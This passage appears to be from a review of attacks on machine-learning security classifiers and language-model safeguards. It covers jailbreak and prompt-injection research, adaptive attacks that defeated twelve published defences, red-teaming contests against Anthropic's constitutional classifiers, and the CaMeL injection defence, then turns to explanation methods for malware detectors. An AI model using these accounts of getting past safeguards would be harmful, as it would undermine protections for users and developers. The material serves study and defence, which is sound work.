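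One likely cause is that once a car's system has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign's type and position in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work every time the camera could recognise it. If the attack works 90% of the time and the camera has 20 independent chances, the sign stays hidden in 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of approaches. Memory makes fake signs more effective because they need to fool the camera only once. With the same 20 chances, a fake that works 10% of the time will fool the camera at least once in 88% of approaches.

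The designers of this memory may not have been thinking of attackers, but it stopped more attacks than many purpose-built defences. It doesn't make the cars safe, because some attacks still disabled a particular function of a particular car every time. The comparison with the original papers also doesn't isolate the memory's effect, because attacks usually weaken when they move from one model to another, even without any memory.

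*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on commercial cloud image recognition services were less effective than other studies have claimed. Those studies reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. The paper attributed the difference to common mistakes in how researchers test.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many people in industry doubt that criminals use any of these methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. The Cylance bypass is consistent with this, since researchers carried it out and no criminal is known to have used it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) raises the same problem with other supposedly real-world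 cases, many of them from a list kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. In some, academics attacked production systems, with no sign that anyone with a motive would do the same.

Apruzzese's team also obtained data from a security company whose deep learning model detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the model gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The team examined a small part of the rest, and the archive published with *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* holds 100 such pages, whose makers used tricks known for decades.

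This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages that the model classified with low confidence. A successful gradient attack would make the model classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never reach the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this in their slides, answering their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

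Attackers choose the method that works with the least effort. Researchers usually measure that effort only by counting queries, which leaves out the hours an attacker spends. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

Knowing the model may not be enough to evade Facebook's spam detection. The system has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to stop attacks that rely on many attempts. Results are delayed, so a spammer cannot easily tell which message triggered which layer.

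Network intrusion detectors are even harder to attack with gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot read or query these models, and that the features constrain one another. It considers blind changes, made without knowledge of the model, a more practical threat, and it rates most defences against gradient attacks a poor investment in this field. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier reviews ignored how often modern models change, which matters because an attack prepared against one version may fail after the next update.

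The two sides disagree less than the slogan suggests. Spammers and phishers evade classifiers deliberately and often, but mostly by guessing. Defenders should therefore deal first with changes that take attackers little effort, and protection that works only against attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable. Gradient attacks matter most where the model is public or stolen, as Magika's case shows. They may also become more common as software takes over work that required an expert, since language models have already broken some published image defences for a few dollars each.

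### How malware detectors age

Detectors also fail when nobody is targeting them, because malware changes over time. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 3.2 million harmless and malicious files gathered over 64 weeks. A detector trained on the first 52 weeks and tested on the last 12 caught 94.48% of the malware, with false alarms on 1% of harmless files, so a few weeks of change did little harm to detection.

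New kinds of malware were harder to detect. The test period included 2,709 files from 75 families, or groups of related programs, that had not appeared in the training data. A separate challenge set held 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. The researchers mixed each group with the same 303,000 harmless files and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector catches more malware with fewer harmless files among its alarms. It was 0.90 for the new families and 0.57 for the challenge set. The challenge set contained more malware, which by itself should have raised its score, so its files were harder to detect than those from the new families.

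Criminals wrote the challenge files before this model existed, so the files show how well malware can evade it without being designed to. Nobody has shown that the criminals were targeting machine learning at all. They may have been trying to evade the fixed signatures and rules that antivirus products also use.

A deliberate attack is far more likely than a few weeks of ageing to make a detector miss a given malicious file. Pierazzi's apps always evaded detection, and the Cylance bypass worked on between half and nine tenths of files. Across all malware, ordinary misses may still matter more. The EMBER2024 detector missed about 16,700 of the 303,000 malicious test files, though some of these would have been hard to detect even when the model was new. Attackers with a bypass that worked on 85% of the files the detector would otherwise catch would have to use it on about 7% of all malware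 to double the number of misses.

The usual remedy for an ageing detector is to retrain it on recent files, which companies that collect malware every day can do often. EMBER2024 covers 64 weeks, which is too short to show what happens to a detector that a hospital installs and leaves unchanged for several years.

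## Classifiers that guard language models

The classifiers described so far choose from a fixed list of answers, so anyone can check whether an attack has worked. Language models write free text, and researchers worry most about two kinds of attack on them. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as help with a chemical weapon. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's interests.

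In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how free text makes attacks and defences harder to evaluate. Researchers have no agreed definition of a harmful answer and usually ask another language model to judge. Many such judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless, and attackers can fool the judges too. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge may score almost perfectly because both models overlook the same things.

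The input has no bound either. For pictures, a bound such as ε made sense because a large enough change, such as replacing a cat with a dog, also changes the right answer. But a developer wants a language model never to explain how to make a nerve agent, whatever the user types. An attacker may therefore use any text, and there is no radius within which a certificate could guarantee robustness.

Automated search for attacks works less well on text than on images. An attacker can shift a pixel value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can't change a word by a small amount. According to Rando's team, gradient methods on text perform close to random search, and skilled people still find better attacks than software does. This also hurts defenders, because they have no text equivalent of PGD for testing and training their models.

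### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Most developers of language model defences have tested them on fixed sets of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve such defences with methods adapted to each. For each defence, they chose whichever automated method looked most promising: following gradients, training a language model by trial and error to write attacks, or running an evolutionary search that keeps and varies the best attempts. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The paper was on the programme of USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference.

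The twelve defences are of four kinds. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
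| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | every case tested |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. On the fixed attacks in one standard benchmark, the rate was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The percentages in the table cannot be used to rank the defences, because the team mostly kept each inventor's own test, and some tests cover jailbreaks while others cover prompt injection.

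The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even when it made no use of how the defence works, so keeping the check secret added only a little protection. Training on a fixed set of attacks failed here, as it had with image classifiers.

The evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of a selection of cases that contestants also attempted, and the contestants succeeded in all of them. The contestants' result pools the efforts of hundreds of people, so a single expert might not have done as well.

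Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. Their results refute the claims that attacks almost never succeed. The results are less informative about how much a filter hinders an ordinary criminal, and the team considers filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

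Newer models are also more vulnerable to a persistent attacker than to a single attempt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attackers changed tactics after each reply, and the defending models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% of the time after fifteen rounds.

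### Building a classifier from written rules

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens what goes into or comes out of a language model. The filters in the table were mostly small models trained on collections of harmless prompts and known attacks. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, starts from a written document instead. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method:

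1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while scaling up the production of restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
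4. A language model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones, which join the training data.
5. The developers train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs, adding a large stock of harmless text so that the classifiers do not block too much.

The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry. When a new danger appears, the developers can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

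After the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore start reading an answer before the whole text has been checked.

### The 2025 tests

Sharma's team wanted above all to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. Someone without training who wanted to make a weapon would need reliable answers about many steps, so one answer would not help him much. If he had a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each of ten independent steps, he would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. Assuming independence favors the defender, because an attacker can try again, and a trick that works on one question often works on the next.

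The team invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail given by a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report contained more than five.

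The contest also showed how hard harm is to measure. Many of the best reports scored well more because of weaknesses in the automatic grading than because of gaps in the classifiers, and the team considered a good deal of the text obtained much less useful than its score suggested. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had triggered.

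That early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any product. The team then built a second version with smaller classifiers, more rules about permitted content and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. Its classifiers cut the success rate of 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts, of kinds left out of the training data, from 86% to under 5%. They added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and, in a sample of 5,000 conversations, raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points. With rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

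People thus spent thousands of hours attacking a version that was not fit for use. They had not set out to attack the usable version, which had the low refusal rate.

### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in a later system of this type. A vulnerability counted as serious if the attack got answers to more than five of eight questions in at least half the usual detail. Four of the attacks got answers to all eight questions, and the attackers reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. One cause of the vulnerabilities was that the output classifier never saw the question, and an answer can look harmless without it.

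Attacks that get past the classifier this way also make the model less competent. When the team applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that someone could find others that reduce accuracy less.

The successor's classifier reads question and answer together. This costs more, so the team put a cheaper screen in front of it. In the final version, the screen is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the internal values that the guarded model computes anyway. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

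final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This design saves compute because the larger classifier rarely runs. Suppose that classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. An intermediate version screened exchanges with a small language model, which used a third of a unit and passed on about 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

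| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small language model as screen | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe as screen | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

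The new system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the older one added about 24%, as it did in 2025. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 ending on January 1, 2026, the new system refused one request in 2,000, or 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own measurement of the older system, 0.073%, is a fairer comparison and makes the improvement much smaller.

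The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Attackers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the older system's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, so even if the final system were no more robust, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The rewards and questions also changed between some of the tests. The prize contest for the intermediate version also produced no jailbreak that answered every question, but experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks with much effort and automated tools.

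OpenAI, like Anthropic, uses classifiers of this kind. According to Cunningham's team, OpenAI's systems first check whether a conversation touches on a dangerous subject such as biology, and run a more compute-intensive classifier only if it does.

### How long an expert needs

Independent tests have measured the same progress by how long an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks models in cooperation with the companies that make them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of these tests. The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the time they needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading models released six months apart. A publicly known attack worked on the first model, while the second required the experts to invent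 a new one.

This comparison covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the institute, said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also said that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. Whoever holds the weights can switch off the safeguard classifiers and cheaply train away the model's refusals, so these safeguards do not protect a stolen model.

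More capable models aren't necessarily safer. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences.

The number of hours an expert needs to jailbreak a system can also fall again. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, human expert time will be a weaker measure of a system's security, as it already is for image classifiers.

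### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Safeguard classifiers and trained refusals both depend on a model recognising an attack. Against prompt injection, developers can instead limit what happens when the model misses an attack. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this by keeping the user's instructions separate from the data the assistant reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as two language models and a program that supervises them.

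A hospital manager might ask an assistant to find the latest invoice from the pump supplier and send the amount to the accounts department. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program to search the mailbox, extract the amount and send it to accounts. The quarantined model reads the email and extracts the amount, but it cannot use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks the rules before every action. One rule might forbid sending hospital data to an address found in an incoming email.

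If the email contains a planted instruction to send patient records elsewhere, the privileged model never reads it and the quarantined model cannot send anything. The plan already exists, so the email's text cannot add a step to it. The separation gives less protection to the accuracy of what the assistant reports, because an attacker can still make the quarantined model report a wrong amount, which the program will pass on.

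CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants carry out simulated tasks while reading planted instructions. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), it was much more secure there than Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two of the defences that Nasr's team defeated more than 95% of the time. But it completed somewhat fewer tasks, a loss that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls comparatively modest. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its task performance as comparable to an undefended assistant's.

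The design prevents the assistant from doing some tasks. If the manager asks it to "do whatever the supplier's email asks", nobody can write the plan without reading the email, and the design forbids obeying the email. Other tasks fail because the privileged model writes a faulty program, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* expects these failures to become less common as models get better at planning and coding. Someone also has to write the rules, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate work.

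Groups of assistants pose a further problem, because an instruction planted in one assistant's database can reach another in a message. CaMeL also does not protect against jailbreaks, because it trusts the user's request, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

### Average attacks and the worst attack

Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work on language models may produce no meaningful progress. Defending against small changes to pictures is a much simpler problem, and researchers have not solved it in ten years, even though they could measure how well they were doing. With language models, results depend on fallible judges, and companies update their systems without notice, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system. Some of this criticism comes from inside the industry, since two of the four people who wrote the paper work at Anthropic.

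Rando's team also discusses replies to its position. One is that slower progress is no sign of failure, because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain content and need not get every answer right. The team objects that the same dangerous knowledge can take so many forms that nobody can say exactly what the model must avoid.

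Rando and his co-authors accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, as many people in the field point out, but they see hardly any improvement against the worst attack. Average and worst-case results can differ widely even within a single test. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 8.3% of the time overall, slightly less often than attacks on GPT-5.4. But in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time, against 7% for GPT-5.4. An attacker who knows this will choose that scenario, so a low average success rate will not protect the user.

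The fall from 86% to under 5% in Anthropic's automated test is also an average-case gain. It is large, and it matters against people who copy a jailbreak from the internet and give up when it fails. In the worst case, defenses still failed: by late 2025 the UK institute had broken every system it tested. Its figures for expert time lie between average-case and worst-case measures, since they show how long it takes to find an attack that works almost everywhere. That time has risen sharply for biological misuse on the best-defended models and hardly at all elsewhere. Seven hours of expert work may deter an amateur but not a government laboratory, and once an expert publishes a jailbreak, amateurs can use it until the company blocks it.

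The remaining reply is that no single defence has to be perfect if a company combines several, such as trained refusals, classifiers, monitoring and bans on suspicious accounts. Rando's team agrees that layered systems have protected users, but objects that their complexity and secrecy prevent outsiders from testing them rigorously. It adds that keeping researchers out has led to serious breaches in other areas of security. The prize contests partly address this objection, because Anthropic told participants in 2025 how its system was built. But the company chose the questions, the scoring and the attackers, and left some details out of the published paper to protect the system.

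Rando and his colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance the science work on narrower, precisely defined problems. CaMeL, whose inventors include Carlini and Tramèr, comes close to meeting this recommendation. An engineer can answer a question about a program, such as whether an assistant can send data to an address taken from an untrusted email, without deciding what counts as harmful.

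## How explanations of a security classifier are computed and checked

Even a detector that nobody can fool gives the hospital's analyst only a score, without the reasons for it. Its developers need those reasons too, because the model may have learned to recognise something that merely accompanied malware in the training data. They can build a model simple enough to understand directly, or compute an explanation afterwards for one that isn't. Manthena, Shajarian and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis*, call these two kinds of model transparent and opaque. Their survey found that most research on explaining malware detectors concerns Android apps.

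### Models that people can read

The toy malware detector gave its example file a score of 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1, where the terms are the contributions of the first, second and third features. These terms fully explain the score. Nobody has to check that the explanation matches the model, because it is the model's own calculation.

DREBIN, the Android detector that Pierazzi's team evaded, works the same way with many more features. It collects an app's permissions, network addresses and suspicious API calls (uses of functions that Android provides), adds up their weights, and can show the user which ones contributed most. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) reported that it caught 94% of the malware in a large collection with few false alarms. A small decision tree is also readable, because it classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions and the path through them explains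 the result.

Developers choose opaque models mainly because they expect them to be more accurate, but sometimes they aren't. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) compared VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security holes in program code, with a linear model that looks only at which groups of three neighbouring symbols occur in the code. When both models wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless snippets, the linear model found 96.3% of the vulnerable ones and the network found 81.8%. The linear model had about an eighteenth as many weights as the network.

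### Dividing an alert between two features

Most methods for explaining opaque models produce an attribution, which assigns each input feature a share of the responsibility for one decision. Shapley values, which can serve as attributions, come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among the players who earned it together. When they are used to explain a classifier, the features are the players and the classifier's score is the payout.

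Suppose an intrusion detector raises an alert about a connection that uses a rare port (a numbered channel for network traffic) and sends a large amount of data out of the hospital. To explain the alert, software runs the detector on four versions of the connection:

| Rare port | Large outbound transfer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 |
| yes | no | 0.3 |
| no | yes | 0.4 |
| yes | yes | 0.9 |

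Together the two features raise the score by 0.8, although on their own they add only 0.2 and 0.3. How much credit each one gets therefore depends on the order in which the software adds them. If the port comes first, it gets 0.2 and the transfer gets the remaining 0.6. If the transfer comes first, it gets 0.3 and the port gets 0.5. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

port: (0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.35
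transfer: (0.6 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.45

The shares add up to 0.8, the whole rise in the score. With more features, the exact calculation becomes impractical, since 20 features have more than a million combinations. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates the shares by scoring a random sample of combinations.

No connection can lack a port, so "absent" has to mean some other value. In the table it means a common port and a small transfer, as in ordinary web browsing. The software could instead compare the connection with the hospital's backup server, which uses the same common port but sends a fair amount of data every night. The last two scores in the table stay the same, because they involve only the port's replacement value. But with the backup server's usual transfer, the detector might give 0.3 on the common port and 0.7 on the rare one. The shares then become

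port: (0.4 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.45
transfer: (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15

The port now matters three times as much as the transfer, though neither the detector nor the connection has changed. Both results are correct, but one explains why the connection scores higher than web browsing and the other why it scores higher than a backup. An analyst who sees only the shares can't tell which comparison the software made, and may investigate the wrong thing.

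### LIME, integrated gradients and LEMNA

LIME fits a simple linear model to the detector's behaviour around one input. It needs only that input and black-box access:

1. Make several hundred copies of the input and set randomly chosen features in each to zero.
2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. Fit a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Return the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

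In the third step, LIME looks for the linear model g that makes the following sum as small as possible, where f is the detector, z a copy and π(z) its weight:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

In the example with two features, suppose the original connection has weight 1, each version with one feature removed has weight 1/2, and the version with both removed has weight 1/4. LIME then assigns 0.40 to the port and 0.50 to the transfer, though different weights would give different shares. These shares add up to 0.90, more than the actual rise of 0.8, because a linear model can't represent two features that reinforce each other.

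Integrated gradients is a white-box method that uses the same slopes as an attacker. The slope at the input itself can mislead. If a score has levelled off near its maximum, every slope there is close to zero, even for the features that drove the score up. The method therefore starts from a baseline input x′, such as one with all features at zero, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. It averages each feature's slope along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature moved:

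share of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A smooth detector that fits the table is 0.1 + 0.2p + 0.3t + 0.3pt, where p stands for the port, t stands for the transfer, and both run from 0 to 1. Along the line, the slope for the port rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and averages 0.35. The slope for the transfer rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and averages 0.45. These averages equal the Shapley values here, but the two methods may give different results for a model with a more complicated shape. The baseline raises the same difficulty as the "absent" value.

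*LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method designed for security data, in which features often depend on one another. The meaning of a byte in a program, for example, depends on the bytes around it. Like LIME, LEMNA alters the input at random and queries the detector, but it fits a mixture of several linear models, so it can follow a curved decision boundary. For sequences such as code, it also limits the total difference between the coefficients of neighbouring features, a technique that the project's code page, *Explaining DL*, calls fused lasso. Coefficients of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 for three neighbouring bytes differ by 1.6 in total, while 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 differ by 0.1. A tight limit rules out the first set, so LEMNA tends to highlight whole stretches of code.

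Guo's team tested LEMNA on a malware classifier and on a neural network that finds where functions begin in compiled programs. They reported that LEMNA's explanations matched the models much better than those of existing methods.

### Checking an explanation against the model

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. Researchers have no list of correct explanations to compare with, so they test faithfulness indirectly. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) removed the features that an explanation ranked highest and measured how quickly the model's score for its original answer fell. A steep fall suggests that the model relied on those features.

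They compared six methods on four neural networks: two that detect Android malware, one that detects malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker. The six were the four methods above, plain gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes shares of the output score back through the network, layer by layer, so that the shares in each layer add up to the same total. The table gives averages over the four networks.

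| Method | Access needed | Score left as top features go (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between repeated runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | white-box | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| LRP | white-box | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.00 | 0.05 or less |
| Plain gradients | white-box | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| LIME | black-box | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
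| LEMNA | black-box | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.29 | 180 |
| SHAP | black-box | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.28 | 4.8 |

Sparsity measures how many features an explanation gives a relevance score near zero. It matters because an analyst can examine only a few features. For one malicious app, LRP marked 14 features as clearly relevant and LEMNA marked 2,048.

The black-box methods were unstable because they depend on random alterations. On the Android detector that reads raw instructions, two runs of the same method on the same app shared at most 4% of their top 50 features. LEMNA also took about an hour to explain the largest app.

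These methods sometimes produced no usable explanation. They learn from altered copies of an app that change the detector's classification. Only a few features make an app look malicious, so removing features at random seldom makes the detector classify a harmless app as malware. On the network built on DREBIN's features, only 31% of harmless apps had at least 5% of their copies classified as malware. An analyst who asks why the detector classified an app as harmless may therefore get an explanation that is all zeros.

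The sixth criterion was robustness, meaning whether a method withstands attacks that make its explanations misrepresent the classifier's decision. Warnecke's team rated all six methods weak based on published attacks and did not run any itself.

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or LRP for people who can see the weights, and LIME for people who can't. The vendor can use the first two, which are better, but the hospital can't because it has only black-box access. As a workaround, the researchers trained copies of two detectors on the detectors' outputs and applied LRP to the copies. The top ten features for each copy matched about 70% of those for the original Android detector and about 55% of those for the original PDF detector.

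The removal test can also mislead. It replaced features with zeros or empty instructions, which can produce inputs unlike any real file. The score may then fall because the input is unusual, even if the model doesn't rely on those features in ordinary use.

Two methods can both score well on this test and still disagree. On VulDeePecker, LIME and integrated gradients did almost equally well (0.571 and 0.574), but the top-ten features differed across all six methods. One code snippet copies 100 characters into a space meant for 50. LIME highlighted the copying command, where the mistake is, and marked an earlier command that fills the source text as evidence against a vulnerability. Integrated gradients highlighted that earlier command. A programmer would probably prefer LIME's explanation, but that isn't evidence that it is faithful to the network, which may have flagged the snippet for a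 bad reason.

In 2024 Lukas and Garcia, in *Bridging the Explanation Gap in AI Security*, added a control that ranks features at random. They trained four kinds of model to detect malicious encrypted traffic from 38 features, using five days of recordings from ten computers. They then replaced features in order of claimed importance until the model changed its answer. A better explanation should require fewer replacements. Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested Anchors, which explains a decision with if-then rules, and RISE, which hides random parts of the input. The table shows the average number of replacements with −1 as the new value, which lies outside the normal range.

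| Model | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | RISE | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.5 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 24.2 | 35.0 | 35.7 | 26.4 | 27.5 |
| Neural network | 8.2 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 13.8 | 16.7 |
| Support vector machine | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.03 | 1.33 |

No method was best in every test. On gradient-boosted trees, a common choice for malware detection, SHAP and Anchors did worse than chance. The results for the support vector machine are of little use for judging explanations, because almost any replacement changed its answer. Checks of this kind are still uncommon. A 2022 review cited by Lukas and Garcia found that explanations were evaluated in only one in five applications to security.

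### Models that learned the wrong thing

Explanations have been most useful to developers, who can compare many of them without time pressure and test what they suggest. Arp's team trained a linear detector like DREBIN on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, a mix that easily arises when researchers draw on a large public archive. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, which showed that the detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

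When the researchers then replaced the Chinese malware with malware from Google's store, the share of malware that the detector caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so anyone looking at accuracy alone would have missed most of the problem. The model's readability made the mistake easy to see, though it didn't prevent it.

Using computed explanations, Warnecke and colleagues similarly found that the PDF detector relied heavily on counts of JavaScript elements, which appeared in 88% of the malicious documents and about 6% of the harmless ones. This makes some sense, but an attacker could hide the JavaScript or do without it. The detector also used the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document, which has no plausible link to security. When the network built on DREBIN's features detected malware, the explanations pointed to a more relevant feature,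 permission to send text messages, which some malware uses to run up charges for the victim.

For VulDeePecker, both teams found brackets, commas and other ordinary punctuation among the most important symbols. Data preparation had cut each snippet to 50 symbols and replaced actual numbers with generic labels. This made the task partly impossible, because the network often could not determine whether a text would fit into the space reserved for it.

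### Turning a traffic classifier into a decision tree

An attribution covers one decision at a time, so a developer may have to read hundreds before a pattern emerges. Trustee, which Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced, produces a single decision tree that imitates the whole model. With the settings they suggest as a starting point, it works as follows:

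1. Have the opaque model label its own training data.
2. Train a decision tree on a random 30% of these data to reproduce the model's labels.
3. Find held-out examples on which the tree and the model disagree, add them to the data again with the model's labels, and train another tree. Do this 50 times.
4. Take the tree that agrees with the model most often and keep only the ten branches that handle the most examples.
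5. Repeat the whole procedure ten times and return the tree that agrees best with the other nine.

The last step is there because single runs sometimes produced a tree that agreed with the others on only about 80% of cases. The pruning also matters because one of the full trees had 899 nodes, too many for anyone to follow.

Jacobs and his co-authors applied Trustee to an existing neural network that recognises traffic passing through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel. The network classified sessions by their first 784 bytes and was almost always right. The decision tree Trustee produced needed only three of those bytes to match the network on every test case, and none of the three had anything to do with VPNs. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked the address header that the local network puts in front of each packet, which moved their later bytes forward. Byte 49 in those recordings was a protocol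 number, either 6 or 17, while in the others it was part of a computer's hardware address and nearly always above 17. Checking whether byte 49 was above 17 was therefore enough to classify almost all the sessions correctly.

The team then changed the three bytes in the VPN sessions to resemble other traffic. The tree would have misclassified every altered session, but the network's accuracy did not change because it could use other shortcuts. Its performance dropped to roughly chance level only when the researchers altered the first 128 bytes. A tree can thus agree perfectly with a model on the test data without working the way the model does, because several shortcuts may lead to the same answers on that data.

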